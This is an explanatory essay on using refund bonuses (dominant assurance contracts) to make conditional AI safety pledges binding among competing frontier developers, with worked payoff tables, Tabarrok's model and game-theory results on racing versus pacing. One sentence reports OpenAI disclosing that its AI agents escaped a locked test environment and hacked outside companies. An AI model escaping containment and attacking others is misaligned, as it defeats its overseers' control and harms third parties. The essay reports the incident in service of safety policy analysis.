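# Refund bonuses for AI safety pledges: how large they must be and who could fund them

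## Safety pledges that bind only if enough developers sign

A safety pledge is a promise by AI developers to accept a restraint, such as outside audits, a waiting period before they release a new model, or a pause in training. Its effect depends mostly on frontier developers, the few companies that build the most capable models. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and several frontier developers or their parent companies are worth more than a trillion dollars. They compete for the same customers, researchers and investors, so a company that accepts a burdensome restraint on its own gives its rivals an advantage.

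A conditional pledge binds the developers who sign it only if enough of them sign. Economists call this an assurance contract. Tabarrok (1998), in *The private provision of public goods via dominant assurance contracts*, added a refund bonus, a payment that signers receive if too few people sign. Under certain conditions the bonus makes signing the better choice whatever the others do, and Tabarrok named this version a dominant assurance contract. The original examples were dikes, bridges and lighthouses. Frontier developers are far richer than neighbors who might fund a dike together, and they also compete with each other.

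### Why developers hesitate to slow down alone

If one frontier developer stops training new models for six months while the others carry on, it loses sales and perhaps staff, and may find it harder to raise money. The world gains little safety, because rivals keep improving their models and one of them takes the lead. Marina Favaro and Jack Clark made this point in *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 Anthropic essay about AI systems that help build their own successors. They wrote that a single company could pause at once, but that this would mainly "change who the front-runner is". They also feared that a badly designed slowdown would let the least cautious developers catch up.

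Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* describes the situation as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by competing, whatever the other does, but both would do better if both held back. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, described the likely result as a race to the bottom on safety.

Competitive pressure does not always stop developers from holding back alone. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked at least two outside companies, and Axios reported that the incident led OpenAI to pause model training. In September Anthropic committed to giving outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, without waiting for other developers to do the same. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to follow, according to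 ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). Two months later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company would delay training its next model by at least six weeks. These steps are modest compared with a long joint pause, and developers' fear of losing ground grows the longer they hold back.

Two different worries lie behind that fear, and Tabarrok illustrated them with a story about villagers who must raise a dike to six feet to hold back a river. One villager lacks assurance. He stays home because he expects too few people to turn up, and a four-foot dike would be useless. His neighbor is free riding. She stays home because she expects enough people to turn up to keep her house dry without her help. A frontier developer can have either motive. It may not want to be the only one that slows down if it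 expects its rivals to keep racing, or it may be tempted to keep racing and take their customers if it expects them to slow down.

Economists call the dike a public good because it protects everyone nearby once it stands, and the builders cannot easily exclude a neighbor who did nothing. Tabarrok uses the dike example again in the *Dominant Assurance Contract aka Refund Bonus Explainer* of August 2026, whose title gives two names for the same mechanism. A lower risk of an AI catastrophe is also a public good, because it benefits everyone, including developers that did not slow down to achieve it.

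### What a threshold does

An assurance contract addresses the worry about wasted effort by taking effect only when the number of signers reaches a threshold. If someone invites N developers to sign and the threshold is K, the contract binds no one until K of them have signed. A developer that signs a pledge with a threshold of four out of five knows that, if the pledge ever binds it, at least three rivals will be bound too.

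Crowdfunding works on the same principle. Donors pledge money to a project and get it back if the total falls short of the target. Cato Unbound's *Making Markets Work Better* (2017) notes that this method has raised billions of dollars but does not fully solve free riding. Someone who expects the project to reach its target anyway can still keep their money and enjoy the result.

The strictest threshold is a unanimity rule, under which every invited developer must sign (K = N). Every developer is then a pivotal signer, meaning that its signature decides whether the pledge takes effect. No developer can free-ride, because if it refuses to sign, the whole pledge fails and its rivals keep racing. However, this also lets any one company block all the others.

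A signature threshold doesn't ensure compliance, because a developer could sign and then go on training in secret. Favaro and Clark wrote that training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos, and that whoever continues while the others pause could inherit the lead. A pledge therefore needs some way to check compliance as well as a threshold. A threshold also can't protect the signers from a competitor that nobody invited. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) quotes Amodei conceding this about China. He argued that if American companies together slow down by more than their lead over Chinese developers allows, the Chinese projects will pull ahead.

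### A small example

In this example, three developers of equal size are considering a pledge to wait three months before releasing each new model. The sums are invented and kept small.

If all three developers wait, each gains $10 million, say because an accident that would damage the whole industry becomes less likely. This gain is the value of the pledge (V). Each also loses $6 million in delayed sales, the cost of complying (S), and so ends up $4 million better off. A developer that waited alone would lose the $6 million and gain almost nothing, so none does. Now suppose a lawyer draws up an assurance contract with a unanimity rule. Signing costs a company $1 million even if the pledge never takes effect, because the company must pay its own lawyers and explain to nervous investors why it is willing to slow down. This is the cost of signing (e). For simplicity, suppose a company recovers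 it if the pledge succeeds.

The table gives the result for one of the three, in millions of dollars.

| Its choice | Both others sign | At least one other refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse | 0 | 0 |
| Sign, with no refund bonus | +4 | −1 |
| Sign, with a refund bonus of 2 | +4 | +1 |

Without a bonus, signing is better on average only if the developer thinks the chance that both others will sign is above one in five, the point where the expected gain (4 × 1/5) equals the expected loss (1 × 4/5). This condition becomes harder to meet as the group grows. If each of the others signs independently and with the same probability, that probability must exceed about 45 percent with three developers and about 76 percent with seven. The others face the same decision, so if all of them expect a refusal, all of them refuse, even though every one of them wanted the pledge.

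Now a funder, meaning whoever promises to pay the refund bonuses, offers each signer $2 million if the pledge fails. If a developer signs and the others don't, it receives $2 million and gains $1 million after subtracting the cost of signing. Signing now gives the developer a better result in both columns of the table, which makes it a dominant strategy, a choice that is better than the alternative whatever the other players do. Any refund bonus (F) above $1 million would have been enough.

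If all three developers see this and sign, the pledge takes effect and the funder pays nothing. The funder must still have $4 million available, because if one developer refuses, the other two are owed $2 million each, and they will count on the bonus only if they believe the funder can pay it.

The example makes two assumptions that favor refund bonuses. If only two of the three developers had to sign, one that expected both others to sign could stay out, keep the $10 million benefit, avoid the $6 million cost and win perhaps $3 million of business from its slower rivals (its gain from staying out, G). It would end up with $13 million instead of $4 million, and the refund bonus would not persuade it to sign, because the funder pays the bonus only when a pledge fails. The example also assumes that each developer gains more from the joint pledge than it loses by complying. If waiting cost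 $12 million instead of $6 million, a developer would lose $2 million by signing alongside the others, so it would also need to be paid when the pledge succeeds.

### Who has offered to slow down if others do

The assumption that developers would gain from a joint pledge is easier to defend now than a few years ago. In *Coordinated pausing* (2023), Alaga and Schuett proposed that whenever one developer's model failed a test for dangerous capabilities, the others should pause similar work too. They considered four ways to bring this about: public pressure, a collective agreement, a shared auditor and a legal duty. The idea then came from researchers at a policy institute, but by the summer of 2026 the developers' own leaders and staff were talking in similar terms.

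Anthropic's statement of June 2026 comes closest to an assurance contract. Favaro and Clark wrote that if systems existed to verify a slowdown, "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause", provided that other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. They added that a real pause would need several well-funded developers, in more than one country, to stop under the same conditions. The statement is an expectation rather than a commitment, and it leaves open how many other developers would have to join.

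On July 28, employees of the frontier developers published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that each company and each country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the automation of AI research, and asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for pacing it. Fortune (2026) counted more than 1,200 signers, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Within days, the software developer Willison put the number at 1,324. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement.

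Support varied by company. According to an early count reprinted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, which used LinkedIn's staff numbers, 9.8 percent of employees had signed at Anthropic, 3.3 percent at OpenAI and 1.9 percent at Google DeepMind. Elon Musk's AI company was conspicuously missing. The signers were asking for preparation, and many would have refused to endorse an immediate slowdown. One signer, John Schulman, the chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, went further and wanted developers to start designing coordination mechanisms voluntarily, before the government got involved.

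On September 3, five state lawmakers from New York, Illinois and California called on all frontier developers to set up a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" at once (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026, *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*). They wanted the companies to negotiate it jointly and third parties to verify it, but did not say how many companies would have to agree before it took effect.

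Nine days later Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), which argues that developers must improve their models more slowly. Berkowitz reported that Musk, Altman and Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of Google DeepMind, publicly endorsed its direction within nine hours. David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, responded by daring OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. Sacks wrote that if they did not, people would know the appeal had been a bid to capture the regulators or an election-season trick.

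A May 2026 proposal would ask individual AI researchers, rather than their employers, to pledge to stop work on AI capabilities for a set number of months if enough of their peers at the frontier developers did the same. It would begin with a survey of the conditions researchers might accept. A website would then publish the number of pledges at each company, with the companies' names hidden, so that signers could see how close they were to the threshold. The provisional list has seven companies, including the Chinese developers Alibaba and DeepSeek. The proposal is modeled on a recent moratorium in which biologists agreed to halt their work on mirror life, organisms made of mirror-image versions of the usual biological molecules.

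A researcher who walks out may lose their job, and one on a work visa may have only 60 days to find another sponsor. Most of that risk comes after the threshold is met and the walkout begins, but a researcher whose employer learned of the pledge could suffer even if it never took effect. The plan reduces this risk of signing by concealing who has signed. A refund bonus would instead compensate researchers for taking it.

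All this is decent evidence that people inside the frontier developers would accept a joint restraint that they would not accept alone, but weaker evidence that the companies would. A chief executive who praises pacing in general gives up nothing, and may gain something if the praise helps to prevent a stricter law. None of the companies' statements contains a threshold, a date or a text to sign. An assurance contract would supply all three, and a company's refusal to sign would then be evidence about its willingness to accept joint restraint. Antitrust law might be an obstacle, as Felstead (2026) pointed out in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*

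Searches found no published scheme that offers refund bonuses to AI developers. The closest match is an online essay. *The Economics of the Asteroid Deflection Problem (Dominant Assurance Contracts)* calls AI safety a public good, says that nobody uses dominant assurance contracts, and illustrates them with a village road. An analysis of frontier developers therefore has to apply the general theory to figures from their industry. In the earlier example, which used invented figures, a $2 million bonus was more than enough because signing cost $1 million and the pledge required everyone to sign, so nobody could free-ride. It remains to work out how large the bonus must be for companies that are worth hundreds of billions of dollars or more and stand to win each other's customers, and who could pay it.

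## How a refund bonus changes the decision to sign

A funder who promises refund bonuses needs to know how small they can be and when it will have to pay them. Tabarrok worked this out in 1998, first for a group whose members all value the public good equally and know that they do, and then for a group whose members each know only how much they value it themselves. The second case fits frontier developers better because they do not know how much their rivals want a safety pledge, but the first is simpler and shows how the mechanism works.

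### The dike game in numbers

In Tabarrok's village, someone who helps build a dike that holds back the river gets a payoff of 900. Someone who stays home while the others build it gets 950, because her house stays dry without her doing any work. If too few people help, anyone who did help loses 100 and gains nothing. The table shows one villager's payoff under four arrangements. The last row adds a refund bonus of 5 to Tabarrok's figures.

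| Arrangement | Others stay home, she stays home | Others stay home, she helps | Others help, she stays home | Others help, she helps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No contract | 0 | −100 | 950 | 900 |
| Work begins only if enough villagers come | 0 | 0 | 950 | 900 |
| Work begins only if every villager comes | 0 | 0 | 0 | 900 |
| Every villager must come, with a refund bonus of 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 900 |

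Without a contract, a villager deciding whether to help build a dike does better by staying home whatever the others do. If they stay home too, she avoids wasting effort worth 100, and if they help, she gains 50 by free riding. Tabarrok separated these motives by imagining a village where nobody would knowingly free-ride, but nobody knows this about their neighbors. A villager who expects the others to stay home still stays home, because she has no reason to work on a dike that will not hold.

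Now the mayor asks everyone willing to help to meet at the town hall, and promises that work will begin only if there are enough of them to raise the dike to six feet. Under this assurance contract, someone who volunteers when too few others do loses nothing instead of 100. The temptation to free-ride remains, although Tabarrok thought that altruism or fear of the neighbors' disapproval might sometimes outweigh it.

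If the mayor will start the dike only if every villager takes part, nobody can free-ride, and the 950 disappears from the table. Everyone helping is then a Nash equilibrium, an outcome in which nobody can do better by changing only their own choice. Nobody helping is also an equilibrium, as is any other outcome in which at least two people stay home, because one more villager taking part would not be enough to start the dike. With 25 villagers there are more than 33 million equilibria, and only one of them produces a dike. With five developers and a unanimity rule, 27 of the 32 possible combinations of signatures are equilibria, and the pledge takes effect in only one of them.

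If signing takes even a little effort, such as a walk to the town hall, nobody signs a contract that they expect to fail. Most of these equilibria then disappear, leaving only those in which everyone signs or nobody does.

With a bonus of 5, an empty town hall is no longer an equilibrium, provided each villager would make the walk for less than 5. A villager who expects the others to stay home now does better by going.

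### Why signing becomes the better choice

In Tabarrok's general contract, an entrepreneur offers N people the terms (F, S, K), and each person accepts or refuses. If fewer than K accept, each person who accepted receives the refund bonus F. If K or more accept, each of them pays S, and the entrepreneur builds the public good, which is worth V to each of the N people, including those who refused. For a developer considering a safety pledge, S is the cost of complying. Tabarrok's entrepreneur can use the signers' payments to fund the project, but the funder of a pledge receives no money from a developer's lost sales.

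Under a unanimity rule with V greater than S, signing is the dominant strategy for the same reason as in the earlier three-developer example. A developer that signs gets V − S instead of zero if all the others sign, and F instead of zero if any of them refuses.

In an example from Cato Unbound, a public good costs $800 and is worth $100 to each of ten people. An entrepreneur asks each of them for $80 and offers those who sign a $5 bonus if anyone else refuses. Everyone signs, and each person gains $20. The entrepreneur could charge almost $100 and keep the difference, but Tabarrok expected competition between entrepreneurs to push the price down to cost.

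If the pledge needs only four of five developers, the bonus still prevents refusals out of pessimism, because a developer that expects the pledge to fail wants to sign and collect the bonus. It does not prevent free riding, so in equilibrium exactly four sign and one stays out. There are five such equilibria, one for each possible free rider, and the contract does not determine which developer gets to free ride. *Early refund bonuses increase successful crowdfunding* (Cason, Tabarrok and Zubrickas, 2021) acknowledges that bonuses can eliminate the outcomes in which a project has no chance, but cannot fully solve the problem of coordinating on one of the good outcomes.

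Free riding also disappears if the entrepreneur can keep non-signers from using the good, as with a toll bridge. Signing is then the dominant strategy at any threshold, because anyone who refuses gets nothing. Nobody can exclude a developer from the benefits of a safer world, but a funder could reserve other benefits for signers.

Under a unanimity rule with V above S, the bonus only has to exceed the cost of signing (F > e). If signing is free, a one-dollar bonus is enough, and the funder never has to pay it.

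A refund bonus can change what people do even if nobody receives it. Tabarrok compared it to deposit insurance, a promise to repay depositors in full if there is a run on their bank, which Diamond and Dybvig analyzed in 1983. Depositors rush to withdraw their savings when they fear that others will withdraw first. If they know they will get their money back anyway, they have no reason to rush, so the run never starts and the insurer pays nothing. Both promises work only if people believe them. Tabarrok assumed an enforceable contract, and wrote that the entrepreneur would pay for the same reason that lotteries pay out prizes after selling the tickets.

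*A Flexible Design for Funding Public Goods* (2018) argues that Tabarrok's result depends on a perfectly sharp jump in the good's value, as if a dike an inch too low were worthless. If the value rises smoothly, however steeply, people may underfund the project under any form of assurance contract.

A safety pledge looks vulnerable to free-riding, because four developers slowing down would probably achieve a good part of what five would. The contract can counter this by releasing the four signers from any duty if the fifth refuses, so that the benefit depends on all five signing. But this works only if the fifth believes the others would then go back to racing. If it expects them to slow down anyway, it can refuse to sign and still benefit from their slowdown.

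### When the developers would lose from the pledge

The outcome is different when V is less than S. Suppose five developers face a unanimity rule and a refund bonus of $2 million. Each would gain $10 million from the pledge and lose $12 million by complying, and signing is free. If four have signed, the fifth refuses because its signature would bring the pledge into force and leave it $2 million worse off. The other four each collect the $2 million bonus and have no reason to withdraw.

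Tabarrok showed that, in general, exactly K − 1 people sign, the contract fails, and the funder owes (K − 1) × F. Here that is $8 million, which is also the most the funder could ever owe. Each developer would rather be one of the four that collect than the one that refuses. If they guessed wrong about each other, all five could sign and end up with a pledge that none of them wanted.

Raising the bonus would increase the funder's bill without changing the fifth developer's decision, because that developer would not receive the bonus whether it signed or refused. To win the fifth signature, the funder would have to offer a success payment of more than $2 million or propose a milder restraint.

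Tabarrok's entrepreneur avoids this outcome by knowing V and setting the price below it. The funder of a safety pledge can propose outside audits instead of a long pause, but it cannot set a developer's lost sales and may misjudge them. Deposit insurance has a similar limit, since it can stop a panic at a sound bank without a payout, but the insurer has to pay when a bank is insolvent. The funder of a safety pledge is most likely to pay when the proposed restraint is ambitious.

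### When developers know only their own values

A funder could ask each developer what the pledge is worth to it, but the answers might be unreliable. In the *Dominant Assurance Contract aka Refund Bonus Explainer*, Tabarrok quotes the economist Paul Samuelson, who warned in 1954 that people have a selfish interest in giving "false signals" about how much they want a public good. A developer hoping for a success payment would have the same reason to sound reluctant.

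In Tabarrok's second model, each person knows how much they value the public good, but the others know only the range of possible values and how likely each one is. A person signs if their value is at or above a cut-off, V*, and otherwise refuses.

To find the cut-off, let p be the chance that the contract succeeds if the person signs, and q the chance that it succeeds if they refuse. On average, refusing brings q × V. Signing brings p × (V − S) + (1 − p) × F. At the cut-off the two are equal, which gives:

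(p − q) × V* = p × (F + S) − F

The difference p − q is the chance that exactly K − 1 of the others sign, which would make this person the pivotal signer. How much they value the good affects their decision only through this chance. In every other case, their signature doesn't change whether the project goes ahead, and signing only means that they pay S if it does or collect F if it fails. A larger bonus lowers the cut-off, so more people sign.

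This example applies the formula to five developers, again with invented figures. Each privately values the pledge at between zero and $100 million, with every value equally likely. Complying costs each developer $50 million, and signing is free. For now, a developer that stays out does not win customers from those that comply.

| Threshold | Refund bonus | Chance that each developer signs | Chance that the pledge takes effect | Funder's average payout |
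|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | None | 32% | 19% | 0 |
| 3 of 5 | $50 million | 50% | 50% | $39 million |
| 5 of 5 | None | 50% | 3% | 0 |
| 5 of 5 | $50 million | 87% | 50% | $93 million |

The rows without a bonus overstate the chance of success, because they ignore a second equilibrium in which nobody signs. Any positive bonus eliminates that equilibrium, but a small one does little else. Under the unanimity rule, a $1 million bonus raises the chance of success from 3 percent to between 6 and 7 percent. To reach 50 percent, the funder has to offer each developer as much as that developer would lose by complying, and then pays in the half of attempts that fail.

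The unanimity rule is also more expensive here than a threshold of three, because a failed pledge usually has four signers to pay when all five signatures are needed, but at most two when three are needed. The $50 million bonus also lowers the cut-off under unanimity to about $13 million. A developer that values the pledge at $20 million will therefore sign, betting that someone else will refuse, even though it would lose $30 million if the pledge took effect.

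Mailath and Postlewaite (1990), in *Asymmetric Information Bargaining Problems with Many Agents*, proved a more general result about decisions that need everyone's consent. If people's values are private and independent, the chance that they agree on a worthwhile change falls toward zero as the group grows, under mild conditions. Property developers face a version of this problem when they need to buy every plot on a street and any owner can hold out. Refund bonuses eased the holdout problem in a recent experiment, according to Marginal Revolution's *Breaking Ground* (2026).

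The pledge is more likely to succeed when developers place similar values on it. If the funder knew that every developer valued the pledge at between $60 million and $100 million, all of them would gain from it, and a unanimity rule with a token bonus would be enough again. Tabarrok found a similar effect for 100 people. When their values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the entrepreneur earns most by requiring 50 signatures. When their values cluster tightly around one half, the entrepreneur earns most by requiring all 100, and the contract succeeds far more often. A funder may therefore do better to find a restraint that even the least enthusiastic developer would accept than to offer a larger bonus.

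### Whether the entrepreneur's profit keeps pace with the group

Tabarrok also asked how much an entrepreneur could earn from such contracts, because profit would encourage people to offer them. If building the good costs nothing, expected profit is K × V* times the chance that exactly K people sign. With values spread evenly between 0 and 1, profit is highest when the threshold is about half the group and the cut-off is about one half. Each person then has a one-half chance of signing, and the project goes ahead half the time.

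Expected profit in this case is proportional to the square root of N, not to N/2, as Tabarrok wrote. K × V* grows in proportion to N, but the chance that exactly half the group signs shrinks as the group grows, from about 8 percent with 100 people to 4 percent with 400. With 100 people, the entrepreneur can expect a profit of about 2 from a good that is worth 50 to the group. With 400 people, the good is worth 200, but the expected profit only doubles to about 4.

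This is a problem for financing a national project this way, but it matters little for a group of about five developers. The chance that exactly three of five sign is 31 percent, and the entrepreneur would earn 19 percent of the good's average total value, compared with 4 percent in the group of 100. More importantly, the funder of a safety pledge collects no payments from the signers, so it has no profit to lose.

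Lattimer and Zubrickas (2023), in *Refund bonuses and revenue equivalence*, used the same formula to show that an entrepreneur can afford refund bonuses by charging a higher price. In the example with five developers and a threshold of three, an entrepreneur could charge each signer about $27 million and offer no bonus, or charge $50 million and offer a bonus of $50 million. In either case, each developer would sign half the time, and the entrepreneur would expect to earn about $47 million.

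The bonus eliminates the equilibrium in which nobody signs. That outcome seems to be a real danger in crowdfunding, since Lattimer and Zubrickas note that nearly half of all Kickstarter campaigns raised less than 20 percent of their target. But a safety pledge cannot pay for its own bonuses, because a higher cost of complying would hurt the developers without bringing the funder any money. The bonuses have to come from someone who wants the pledge for other reasons.

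### Sharing a fixed pool

In the contracts described so far, everyone either signs or refuses, and each signer is offered the same bonus. In *The provision point mechanism with refund bonuses*, Zubrickas (2014) lets people choose how much to contribute. If the total falls short of a target, they get their money back and share a fixed pool of bonus money in proportion to their contributions. Developers could use this version to fund joint safety research, or to make a pledge in which each company chooses how many weeks to delay its next model and the weeks must add up to a target.

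If total contributions are below the target, anyone can claim a larger share of the bonus pool by offering a little more. If they are above it, anyone can save money by offering a little less. Damle, Moti and colleagues (2018) use this argument in *Designing Refund Bonus Schemes for Provision Point Mechanism in Civic Crowdfunding* to show that contributions in equilibrium must equal the target exactly.

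This works only if the pool is not too large. Let H be the target and B the pool, and suppose that contributions have just reached H. Someone who contributes x and values the project at V gains V − x. If they gave very slightly less, the project would fail and they would receive almost x/H of the pool. They will keep contributing x only if V − x is at least B × x/H, so x can be at most V × H/(H + B). Adding up these maximum contributions shows that the group can reach the target only if B is no greater than the group's net value from the project, which is its total value for the project minus H. Chandra, Gujar and Narahari (2016), in *Referral-Embedded Provision Point Mechanisms for Crowdfunding of Public Projects*, state the same limit as a theorem, which they credit to Zubrickas.

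The project costs $800 and is worth $100 to each of the ten people, so its net value is $200. With a bonus pool of $200, the only equilibrium is for each person to contribute $80. Each then gains $20 from the project and would get about $20 from the pool if the group narrowly missed the target, so nobody gains by contributing slightly less.

With a pool of $300, nobody would contribute more than about $73 to a project that is about to succeed, which adds up to only $727, short of the $800 target. If contributions reached $800, someone would reduce theirs to collect the bonus. If the total was below $800, everyone would want to give slightly more to increase their share of the bonus, but not enough to reach the target. No set of contributions is stable, so there is no pure-strategy equilibrium, meaning one in which each person makes a definite choice instead of picking at random.

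Timing causes another problem. Damle and colleagues point out that if people can watch the total rise on a website, they have no reason to contribute early, because late contributors get the same bonus. Everyone then rushes to contribute just before the deadline, and the project often fails in practice. They propose a bonus that shrinks the longer people wait. The funder of a safety pledge could do the same, or collect sealed signatures and open them all on one day.

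A fixed bonus for an all-or-nothing signature has no such strict upper limit. When contributors share a bonus pool, one of them can make the project fail by giving a dollar less and still collect nearly a full share. Under a unanimity rule, a developer can make the pledge fail only by refusing to sign, which forfeits its bonus. Signing therefore remains the dominant strategy even if F is larger than V − S.

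However, a large bonus gives the developers a reason to collude. Suppose five of them would each gain $4 million from a successful pledge, or $20 million in total. If one agrees with the others to refuse, the other four collect their bonuses and can give it a share. With any bonus above $5 million, the four bonuses total more than $20 million, so all five developers could make more money if the pledge fails than if it succeeds.

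## How large the bonus must be when the signers are rivals

A developer that stays out of a safety pledge can take its rivals' customers while they wait, whereas a villager who stays home while her neighbors build a dike saves herself some work but takes nothing from them. The developer's extra profit is its gain from staying out (G), and a funder who ignores it may offer far too small a bonus.

### The condition for signing

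Suppose a developer believes the pledge will take effect with probability p if the developer signs and q if it refuses. If it refuses and the others still reach the threshold, it gets both the safer world (worth V) and the extra business (worth G). Refusing is therefore worth q × (V + G) on average.

Signing costs a developer e whether or not the pledge takes effect. In the earlier three-developer example, a company recovered this sum if the pledge succeeded. Here it does not, because a customer who left on hearing about the slowdown may not come back. With probability p the pledge takes effect, and the developer gains V and loses S. Otherwise it collects the refund bonus F. On average, signing is worth p × (V − S) + (1 − p) × F − e.

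The developer signs if this is at least as much as it expects from refusing, so the bonus must satisfy:

F ≥ [e + q × (V + G) − p × (V − S)] / (1 − p)

When e and G are zero, this formula is the rule Tabarrok gave for people who know only their own values. It does not include the company's market value, so a trillion-dollar developer needs a larger bonus than a small one only if it has more to lose by signing or more to gain by refusing.

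The next three cases apply the condition to five developers. All sums are invented and in billions of dollars, and signing costs each developer 1.

### A pledge that every developer wants

In the first case the pledge needs all five signatures, V is 60 and S is 50. The pledge cannot take effect if the developer refuses, so q is zero and G drops out. The condition becomes F ≥ (1 − 10p) / (1 − p). The right-hand side is largest, at 1, when the developer is certain that someone else will refuse, so any bonus above 1 makes signing the dominant strategy. If all five sign, each ends up 9 better off and the funder pays nothing.

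For a company worth $1 trillion, a bonus of just over $1 billion, about 0.1 percent of its value, is enough because the bonus only has to cover the cost of signing. The same bonus would be enough if V and S were both twice as large.

### A pledge that costs more than it is worth

The second case keeps the unanimity rule but lowers V to 30. A developer now loses 20 if the pledge takes effect, on top of the 1 it spent on signing, and the condition becomes F ≥ (1 + 20p) / (1 − p). The bonus must be 22 if the developer thinks there is a 50 percent chance that all the others will sign, 190 at 90 percent, and 2,080 at 99 percent. The funder has to promise more as the pledge becomes more likely to succeed, because the developer is then less likely to collect the bonus.

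When p reaches 1, the developer is the pivotal signer. It would lose 21 by signing, and no refund bonus can win it over.

### A pledge that needs only four signatures

In the third case, the developers want the pledge as much as in the first (V is 60 and S is 50), but four signatures are enough, and a developer that stays out takes business worth 20 from the others. One of the five developers puts p at 0.8 and q at 0.5. The table shows what it would gain or lose.

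| What the other four do | Chance | If it refuses | If it signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four sign | 50% | +80 | +9 |
| Exactly three sign | 30% | 0 | +9 |
| Fewer than three sign | 20% | 0 | F − 1 |

Refusing is worth 40 on average. The first two rows add 7.2 to the average value of signing, so the last row must add the other 32.8 to match that. The outcome in the last row has a 20 percent chance, so F − 1 must be 164 and the bonus must be 165.

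The bonus would have to be 115 even if there were no business to win, because most of the problem is ordinary free riding. When the other four have signed, the developer gets V whether it signs or not, and by signing it gives up S, G and e, a total of 71. The size of the business does matter under these conditions. If V, S and G all doubled, the bonus would rise to 325.

### Unanimity or a lower threshold

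The funder can avoid most of this expense by having the pledge take effect only if every invited developer signs. *Contracting with Externalities* (Segal 1999) studies a principal who makes deals with several agents whose choices affect one another. If each agent's deal can depend on what the others tell the principal, the principal can reach an efficient outcome by threatening anyone who refuses with the harshest possible punishment. A unanimity rule is a mild threat of this kind, because refusing only leaves a developer in the race it is already in.

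The drawback of requiring unanimity is that one unwilling company can block the pledge. A funder who knows which company that is could leave it out and require all of the other four to sign. None of those four could then hope to stay out while the others are bound. A threshold of four out of five would also end with four developers bound, but each of the five could hope to be the one that stays out.

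Leaving out the fifth developer makes the pledge less valuable to the rest. If V fell from 60 to 52 and S stayed at 50, each of the four would still gain 1 after paying for its signature, and a bonus of just over 1 would still be enough. If V fell below 51, the funder would also have to pay the signers if the pledge succeeded. Companies might also exaggerate their reluctance in the hope of being left out.

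### What a success payment buys

A success payment (R) goes to each signer when the pledge takes effect. In the second case, a developer loses 21 if everyone signs, so the success payment must exceed 21 to make signing worthwhile. The funder must also offer a refund bonus of just over 1, because a developer that expects someone else to refuse would otherwise not spend the 1 it costs to sign.

The table gives the payments that would make signing a dominant strategy in each case.

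| Case | Refund bonus | Success payment to each signer | Funder's bill if all five sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five must sign, V = 60 | Just over 1 | None | 0 |
| All five must sign, V = 30 | Just over 1 | Just over 21 | About 105 |
| Four of five must sign, V = 60, G = 20 | Just over 1 | Just over 71 | About 355 |

A refund bonus that works costs the funder nothing, but a success payment is due whenever the pledge takes effect.

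In the second case, a funder could try to avoid success payments by promising a very large refund bonus and hoping that the developers sign for the chance of collecting it. In one equilibrium, they do. With a bonus of 22, each developer signs with a probability of 84 percent, the pledge takes effect 42 percent of the time, and the funder pays 46 on average. With a bonus of 190, the pledge takes effect 88 percent of the time and the funder pays about 93 on average.

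Using refund bonuses instead of success payments doesn't save the funder money. Developers can always get zero by refusing to sign, so the bonuses must cover their costs of signing and what they lose on average when the pledge succeeds. For each pledge that takes effect, the funder pays about 110 with the smaller bonus and 106 with the larger one, compared with 105 for success payments. The funder also risks owing 190 to each of four developers at once.

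Making each player's payment depend on what the others do saves money. *Contracting for Coordination* (Halac 2024) gives an example with two players, in which a player that acts loses 1 if the other also acts and 2 if the other does not. A principal who pays each player only for its own action must give one player 2, so that it will act whatever the other does, and then give the other player 1. The total is 3, and identical players receive different amounts. If payments could depend on whether both players act, the principal could promise each player that acts slightly more than 1 if the other also acts and slightly more than 2 if the other does not. Both would act, and the total would be about 2.

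Economists have studied the more expensive kind of contract at length because many principals cannot use the cheaper kind. Chan (2025), in *Weight-ranked divide-and-conquer contracts*, notes that contracts that depend on other people's actions easily produce a single equilibrium in most such models, but that principals often have to deal with each agent separately. *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026), a survey of research on incentives, also compares the two kinds and says that arbitrarily small bonuses can make cooperation a dominant strategy if the principal observes every agent's actions and can base each reward on them. The funder of a public pledge can do this easily because it only has to count signatures.

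### Whether developers distrust each other or prefer to race

Refund bonuses are cheap in the first case because the developers want the pledge and only doubt one another. Whether real developers are in that position depends on how dangerous they think the race is. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) works this out for two firms that care only about profit.

In their model, each of two firms can change its speed at any moment, from a complete pause to full speed. Safety research advances at a fixed rate, slower than a firm at full speed. Once the more capable firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits, and the risk may grow as the gap widens. Until a disaster happens, a firm earns more as its own models improve and less as its rival's models improve.

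When the risk is low, two firms that start even cannot keep pacing themselves, because either would gain by racing. This resembles the second case, in which the developers lose from a joint pledge. When the risk is high, an endless race is no longer an equilibrium, because at least one firm would gain by slowing down for a while even if its rival kept racing. At intermediate risk, racing and pacing are both equilibria. A refund bonus suits this middle range, where both firms would be better off pacing but each races if it expects the other to race.

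One of their numerical examples lies in that range. A firm with a small lead considers slowing down until its rival catches up and then racing again, while the rival races throughout. For each dollar of its current rate of profit, the leader can expect 0.3396 from this plan and 0.3448 from racing from the start, so slowing down alone costs it about 1.5 percent. By the model's formula, two level firms that pace together forever would each get 0.40, or 16 percent more than from racing. Fear of slowing down alone can therefore prevent this gain, even though the loss would be much smaller.

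Faster safety research, greater danger and more patient owners all make pacing easier to sustain. But when the risk rises linearly, even very fast safety research does not eliminate the racing equilibrium, so the firms would still have reason to distrust each other.

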